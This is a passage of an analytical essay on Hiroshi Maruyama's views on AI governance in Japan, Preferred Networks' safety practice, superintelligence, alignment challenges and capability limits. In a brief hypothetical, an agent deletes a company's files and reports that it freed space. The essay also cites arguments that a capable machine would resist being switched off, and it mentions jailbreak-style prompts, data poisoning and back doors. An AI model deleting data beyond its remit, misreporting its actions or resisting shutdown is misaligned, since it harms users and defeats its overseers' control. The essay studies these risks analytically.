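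Japan's Cabinet Office then formed a council to write principles for a human-centric AI society. Maruyama was a member, but his colleague Yusuke Doi attended the first meeting on 8 May 2018 in his place, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Doi submitted an opinion paper from PFN and told the council that Maruyama had drafted it.

In that paper, Preferred Networks (PFN) asked the council to say which "AI" it meant. If the council meant general AI, PFN cautioned that there was no known technical path to it and that discussions that started from fiction could draw attention away from real risks. The communications ministry had just circulated a story about a family with a household robot in the 2030s. If the council meant information systems in general, PFN thought it should say so and drop the word "AI". The ministry's draft guidelines defined AI software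 as software that changes its output or program by learning in use. PFN pointed out that this would cover ordinary Japanese typing software, which moves a user's usual choices up the list. If the council meant systems built with statistical machine learning, PFN wanted experts who understood the technique to lead the discussion. It warned that applying conclusions about one type of AI to another could destroy benefits or hide risks.

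Other members gave good reasons for writing broad principles early. Takehiro Oya, a legal philosopher, used the example of drones to argue that light rules in advance also protect innovation. If harm appears before there are any rules, the public may immediately demand very strict ones, which are hard to loosen. Kidawara, of a national communications research institute, reported that companies were holding back dialogue systems for fear of what the systems might output, and thought guidelines would help the companies. Takeda of Hitachi wanted a few principles as simple as the UN's development goals, so that countries could agree on them and point out violations later. The communications ministry made a similar case in a presentation to an international forum, which argued that shared guidelines would increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks (Tsuchiya, 2018).

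Nakagawa of RIKEN raised a problem that PFN's categories do not handle well. Trading systems that react to one another can cause a sudden market crash that none of them would have caused alone. Principles for one technique may overlook such a crash, and the same applies to social media. Doi told the council to keep Facebook's possible influence on the US presidential election separate from AI. Less than two years later, Maruyama was urging AI researchers to warn the public about machine learning in social media. Both positions make sense if the cause is optimisation on social networks rather than "AI", but then the public needs a principle that covers those networks whether the cause is called optimisation or AI.

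PFN's demand for definitions also had support. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the AI society's ethics committee, said that companies could avoid rules for "AI" while nobody could say whether Google counted as AI. Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo had asked the ministry's council in 2016 who should follow its guidelines, when and how. Companies need a definition of AI to know whether a duty to test or report applies to them, although a principle against secretly manipulating people can work without one. When the Cabinet Office published its principles in March 2019, it kept "AI society" in the title rather than PFN's suggestion, "a society in which inductively developed information systems are widespread".

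Maruyama's question in 2017 about whether distillation counts as copying was part of a wider dispute over trained models. In 2016 Matsuo and colleagues asked in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial intelligence and ethics") who owns a model trained on other people's data and how others may reuse it. The economy ministry turned to contracts, and PFN joined the discussions. In one of the ministry's cases, a large company supplies data and money and an AI start-up builds the model. The company wants control, while the start-up wants to sell the technology elsewhere. The ministry's options included sharing profits and barring the start-up from working for competitors for a limited time.

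### PFN's policy and its practice

Maruyama's three duties reappear in Preferred Networks' policy, *AI Governance*, as the principles "Communicate right", "Fear right" and "See what we don't want to". In Japanese, they match the essay's headings word for word. The company does not name the policy's author.

PFN's promises are narrower than the duties Maruyama wanted researchers to accept. He asked researchers to face uncomfortable questions about society's values, whereas PFN promises to respond sincerely to discoveries that are inconvenient for the company. He also wanted researchers to warn the public about technology that interferes with free will. PFN promises to consider every risk it can foresee in its own technology but doesn't mention manipulation. It also now commits to respecting individual rights and to paying attention to bias, privacy, data sources and security.

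PFN has built internal rules under the policy. In *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方*, Oono (大野, 2025) described company-wide governance rules, quality guidelines that refer to those of QA4AI, and a document in which each project records which guidelines it follows and why. Business units manage risk first, a risk committee reviews their work, and internal auditors check both. The structure also includes the Audit and Supervisory Committee, which Maruyama now chairs. Oono acknowledged that PFN was still working out how to manage the quality of large language models.

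A month later the company answered an international questionnaire. According to Preferred Networks' *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it was still considering tests for bias. It gave inconsistent answers about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. In one answer it was "considering" red teaming for its language models, but elsewhere it reported red teaming when necessary. It had published information about the training data of one large model, and its terms of use or user guides stated significant limits on performance, but it disclosed test results only when a contract required it.

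This falls short of "Communicate right", under which PFN promises to disclose as clearly as possible what its technology can and cannot do. Some results may concern a client's confidential system, but a user who reads about a limit without seeing the tests cannot judge how serious it is. An independent body with secret test data, which Maruyama proposed in 2017, could publish results without exposing the client.

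### Japan's rules in 2026

In 2025 Maruyama listed five kinds of governance. The strictest is law with penalties, such as the EU's AI Act. The others are soft law that people are expected to try to follow (such as the OECD's recommendation on AI), then industry self-regulation, an organisation's internal rules, and private contracts. PFN's policy is an internal rule, and its disclosure of test results depends on private contracts.

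Japan has mostly chosen soft law. Its AI law, Act No. 53 of 2025, promotes AI research and use. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI "must cooperate", while research institutions and the public need only try to. But the government told parliament that businesses too are only required to make an effort, according to the communications ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines, and the AI Guidelines for Business are central to that work.

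*AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino [飯野], 2024) shows that these guidelines belong to a series that began with the communications ministry's 2017 draft. On 31 March 2026, the ministries issued version 1.2, which added AI agents and physical AI, including robots and vehicles, and clarified ambiguous terms such as "learning" and "data". At the ministry's meeting that month, Nakagawa recommended an OECD report that distinguishes an AI agent, which pursues one goal with some independence, from agentic AI, which splits a large goal among several agents. PFN had asked for this kind of distinction in 2018.

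The guidelines are voluntary, but they could influence court decisions. Kozuka, another member, argued that developers who follow socially accepted steps should not be found negligent, and that the guidelines can set out those steps. The government is taking a similar approach to copyright, with a draft code on generative AI and intellectual property under which companies comply or explain why they do not. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, asked which article of the AI law the code is based on and what would count as an adequate explanation.

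Many companies do not yet know where the guidelines would apply. Forty-seven of 115 member companies answered a survey by the AI Governance Association, and about nine in ten of them could not tell whether their partners and suppliers were using AI.

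## From artificial general intelligence as fiction to living with superintelligence

Japan's guidelines deal with AI that companies already build or sell. Maruyama has also considered superintelligence (超知能 or 超知性), machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence in every respect. What he said about it changed between 2020 and 2025.

In his essay from around 2020, Maruyama still treated machines with general intelligence as science fiction, not a present threat. He did worry about other technology, and reported the view of Susumu Hayashi, a historian and former mathematician, that social media and the machine learning behind them were becoming a threat comparable to nuclear weapons.

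By 2025 he was giving talks on the subject. On 4 March he presented *超知能のある社会* ("A society with superintelligence") at an online symposium for World Engineering Day. The programme from 日本工学会 (2025), the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies, also lists him on a panel about the role and future of engineers. A longer talk, *人工知能研究の今までとこれから*, ends with much of the same material. Its slides give no host or date, but they include a defence ministry guideline from June 2025, so this version dates from that month or later. The website hosting the slides also hosts papers from ASPI, a defence study group. However, 荒木 (2025) does not list Maruyama among the speakers at the group's meetings from April to September, either in *令和7年度１／四半期の勉強会（A）の概要について* or in a report on the following quarter.

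The change in Maruyama's view is smaller than it looks. In 2020 he was judging the threats of that time, and he already accepted that computers would exceed human thinking in many respects. Large language models came between then and his mid-2025 slides, where he describes such a model as a probability, Pr(w|c), that the word w comes next in the context c, and recalls researchers' surprise that it could do so much. He does not explain how it would become a superintelligence. His chart shows human and machine intelligence on a single scale, without dates.

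### Whose thinking AI reproduces

Maruyama divides the history of AI by the kind of thinking researchers tried to reproduce. For about fifty years they worked on the thinking clever people do, such as solving puzzles, winning at chess and doing algebra. People supplied exact rules and the computer searched for an answer.

In one of his examples, from the Battle of the Atlantic, the physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues had to arrange convoys so that submarines sank as few ships as possible. They hypothesised that a submarine's chance of success depended on how densely the escorts lined the edge of the convoy. If a convoy doubles in length and width, it holds four times as many ships, but its edge only doubles, so a large convoy needs fewer escorts per ship. Once people have supplied the model and the goal, only an optimisation problem remains.

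For the next fifteen years researchers worked on kinds of thinking that ordinary people do, such as recognising a picture or holding a conversation, and they turned from written rules to statistical models. Maruyama expects the next stage to be thinking that people cannot do.

### Goals that people cannot state

If people cannot follow a machine's reasoning, a lot depends on the goal they give it. Maruyama borrows an example from a 2017 lecture by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A person tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot goes to Starbucks, kills the other customers in the queue and brings back the coffee. It has followed the instruction, which did not mention the other customers.

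Maruyama concludes that human instructions are always incomplete. He connects this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. Because a machine cannot check every fact about the world before it acts, it needs some way to tell which facts matter.

Adding "do not kill anyone" would rule out one bad plan, but the robot could still push the customers aside. Maruyama compares setting many requirements to showing your hand in rock-paper-scissors after seeing the other player's. People often discover what they wanted only when they see a result they dislike. He also cites King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

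Software requirements have long had this problem. Developers usually handle it by correcting an early version with the customer, which works when mistakes do little harm but not when a machine's first mistake is irreversible, as with the coffee robot.

Another of his examples is a puzzle from a 2020 lecture by a speaker named Sakura (佐倉). Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 7, and many people get this wrong. Now suppose the cards stand for four customers in a bar and show "beer", "cola", "age 25" and "age 16", and the rule is that minors may not drink. Most people see at once that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Maruyama comments that people react very sharply to breaches of social norms.

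This may explain why people can object to a bad result even when they could not have written the rule against it. That ability is a reason to have people review a machine's plans before it acts. But reviewers have to understand a plan to object to it, and they may not understand a superintelligence's plans. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, learn it from people's behaviour and let people switch them off. Maruyama uses Russell's problem but does not discuss this remedy.

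### Eighteen open problems

For the risks of language models, Maruyama relies on a survey by Anwar and colleagues (2024), *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. He summarizes each of its eighteen challenges in about a line.

| Area | The challenges in Maruyama's summary |
|---|---|
| Understanding the model | Nobody knows why learning from a prompt works so well. Tests cannot measure ability correctly, because its "shape" differs from that of human intelligence. Larger models may not improve in every field. Step-by-step reasoning looks logical but is not always right. Giving a model an objective and letting it act alone seems very risky. Current models have not trained among other agents. Making a model safe lowers its performance. |
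| Development and operation | Changing the training data does not make a model safe. Users can get round the effects of fine-tuning. Test sets are biased. Tools for explaining results are missing or unreliable. Some prompts bypass the designer's intentions. It is unclear whether attackers can plant poison or back doors in training data. |
| Society | The designer's intentions may not reflect society's values. Whatever has both good and bad uses will attract bad ones. People may come to depend on models too much. The effects on jobs and the economy may be disruptive. There is no agreement on governance. |

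He presents the list without ranking the challenges or proposing solutions, and some of his summaries are too absolute. For example, how much a safety measure reduces performance depends on the user. A filter that blocks questions about explosives may hinder a chemist but makes no difference to a bank's customer assistant.

The challenge about letting a model act alone raises the coffee robot problem for present-day systems. Maruyama defines alignment by what a model generates, and his examples of failure are a Google chatbot that told a user to die, false statements presented as fact, and instructions for making bombs. An agent could avoid all of these and still do harm, for example by deleting a company's files and reporting that it had freed some space. He writes only that the risk seems large, and gives no probability for this kind of harm or for any wider catastrophe.

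He illustrates the challenge about society's values with a 2025 conference paper by Ito and Takada on censorship-like fine-tuning in Chinese language models. Developers can use the same technique to block instructions for making bombs or to block political criticism, so whether a model is aligned depends on who decides what it should refuse.

### Knowledge beyond human intuition

Maruyama asks what people want from AI. Chatbots and image generators are entertaining, but he wonders whether they only copy what people can already do. He suggests that a superintelligence would be more useful for finding new materials, drugs, scientific laws and engineering designs, and even for designing better legal systems. He thinks it would be especially useful where human intuition works badly, and cites his essay *高次元科学への誘い* ("An invitation to high-dimensional science").

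Intuition fails partly because there are so many variables. A small colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, and a deep network represents the relations among them. People can see the pattern in a picture, but they have no sense for perceiving one in 30,000 measurements of a chemical or a human body.

His main examples come from companies he has worked for. PFN and ENEOS developed Matlantis, which simulates materials at the atomic scale. PFN says it runs more than 10,000 times as fast as conventional methods. Its training data consists of more than 59 million atomic structures, and generating them took the equivalent of 2,264 years of computation on one graphics processor.

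He also entered the results of four of his own blood tests, each covering 19 items, into Kao's model of the human body. He was 64 and had taken medicine for high blood pressure since 2005. The model returned a list of disease risks, some of them new to him, but he does not report whether a doctor confirmed any of them.

A third example, a network that compresses weather radar data from 355 megabits per second to under 10, is useful engineering but not a discovery. Maruyama's more general case is working backwards from incomplete observations. An enemy's position determines what each sensor should read, and a network can learn to infer the position from the readings, even when some sensors are missing.

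### The Tower of Hanoi and the proofs of 2026

In the mid-2025 slides, Maruyama advised against using language models for problems that algorithms handle well. He cited *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, which tested models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. He wrote that even models trained to reason failed at ten disks, while a short program solves the puzzle with about twenty in an instant.

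The program is short because the puzzle repeats itself. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a million for twenty. If a model writes out every move and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, its chance of a perfect solution for ten disks is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. A model can thus know the method and still fail through small slips. Maruyama's practical advice remains sound, and a model that can run code can follow it by writing the program itself. But the puzzle turned out to be a poor guide to how far such models could go.

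*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, discusses a disproof of a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Anthropic's model Fable helped find the counterexample, which Tao called extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. The proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

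The following month, OpenAI's AI found an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have, according to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). Researchers had long sought such an algorithm. Linear programming finds the best value of a linear formula under linear limits, and Maruyama had used it to show how people give a computer a model.

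These results strongly support Maruyama's view that AI is most valuable when it finds what people could not. They also make his distinction between imitation and discovery less clear, because Fable is a general model that learned from human writing, and he had grouped such models with the thinking of ordinary people.

They also show a way around one limit he had stressed since 2017, that nobody can guarantee a learned model is 100% correct. A conventional program checks the proofs and accepts only valid ones, so the model can propose any number of faulty ones. Maruyama described this combination of search and test in 2021. It works here because mathematicians can state a conjecture exactly. Clinical trials test new drugs more slowly and with less certainty. There is no agreed test for a better legal system, so success in mathematics is little evidence that AI could design one.

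### People and their tools

Maruyama treats superintelligence as more than a rival to people. He quotes Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist, who defines the singularity as the moment when humans transcend biology through technology. Maruyama points out that, by a loose version of that definition, the singularity has already happened several times. Language let people share knowledge, farming and money let societies grow, and printing gave them a lasting common memory. Engines multiplied physical work and computers multiplied mental work. He asks whether AI is essentially different from these earlier advances but does not answer.

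His evidence for a hopeful answer comes from the board game Go. The standard of professional play had been flat for decades when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the best players in 2016. The standard then rose sharply, according to a 2023 study in *PNAS* by Shin and colleagues, who used a Go program to rate professionals' moves since 1950. Maruyama calls this the evolution of a civilisation in which people and machines live together, rather than of human beings themselves.

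Go is a favourable case because its rules and goal are fixed and people still want to watch other people play. A translator whose clients switch to a machine may also learn from it, but loses the work. The Go players studied with the program without merging with it, so their progress is better evidence for learning from machines than for merging with them.

### Contain or embrace

Both 2025 talks end with a choice, which Maruyama words in English as "contain" or "embrace". Containing machines means binding them with rules so that they do not threaten people. His examples are the EU's AI law and Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. He lists three drawbacks, the last of which he does not explain: it may be impossible to write rules without gaps, some people may not follow them, and an extraterrestrial civilisation might regard a human-centred civilisation as a threat.

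Embracing machines means merging with them, so that human civilisation as a whole becomes something higher. He refers to Kurzweil and to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*. The drawbacks are that individual identity may blur, people may lose much of what makes them human, and society may have to rethink basic human rights. He does not say which option he prefers.

Some of the background is in the March slides, where Maruyama asks why the people who worry about losing control of AI are so often white men. He answers that this worry is "an agenda of the strong", a phrase he credits to another writer, rmaruy, and then asks how superintelligence looks to those who are not strong. A spare slide cites John Dower's history *Embracing Defeat* and describes Japan after August 1945 as embracing the values of its former enemies. This may be where he got the word "embrace". A country that has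 already lived under a stronger power may not see being overtaken as the end of everything.

The argument has limits, because who worries about a danger does not show how large it is, and people with little power may have the most to lose if the powerful lose control. Also, Japan's occupiers were human beings who needed food and safety as the Japanese did, and they left after seven years, whereas a superintelligence might not share those needs or leave.

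The two options also overlap. A pacemaker, for example, is part of its owner's body, and regulators set strict rules for it. If humans and AI merge, somebody still has to decide what goals the merged civilisation should pursue and whether people may refuse to join. Another spare slide describes a less dramatic arrangement. It draws on a conversation between Yuval Noah Harari and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about a society in which civic-minded "hacktivists" constantly watch what is going on. Maruyama suggests that engineers could take on this role.

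Maruyama engages little with Western writers on AI safety, apart from Russell and the survey by Anwar and colleagues. Neither talk mentions Nick Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Their argument is relevant to "contain" because the drawbacks Maruyama gives for it concern gaps in the rules and people who break them, but not a machine that works against its rules.

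### Limiting what machines can do

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another form of containment, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Unlike Asimov's laws, which govern what a machine does, these limits govern how capable it may become, so nobody has to foresee every harmful action. This avoids part of Maruyama's first drawback. The second remains, because a company outside the agreement can still exceed the limits.

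Such limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's suggestion is perplexity, which is based on the same probability Pr(w|c) that Maruyama used to explain language models. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln Pr(wᵢ|cᵢ)).

If a model gives each correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words, and if that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Another of Maruyama's slides shows the finding of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) that prediction loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters.

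In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied to OpenAI that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error for a reward and can become more capable without predicting text any better. Maruyama's list contains a similar objection, that tests cannot properly measure an intelligence shaped differently from human intelligence. That objection also applies to his own chart, which puts the two on a single scale. A model can prove a famous conjecture and still misread a simple picture, so a limit based on one number could be too strict for some abilities and too loose for others.
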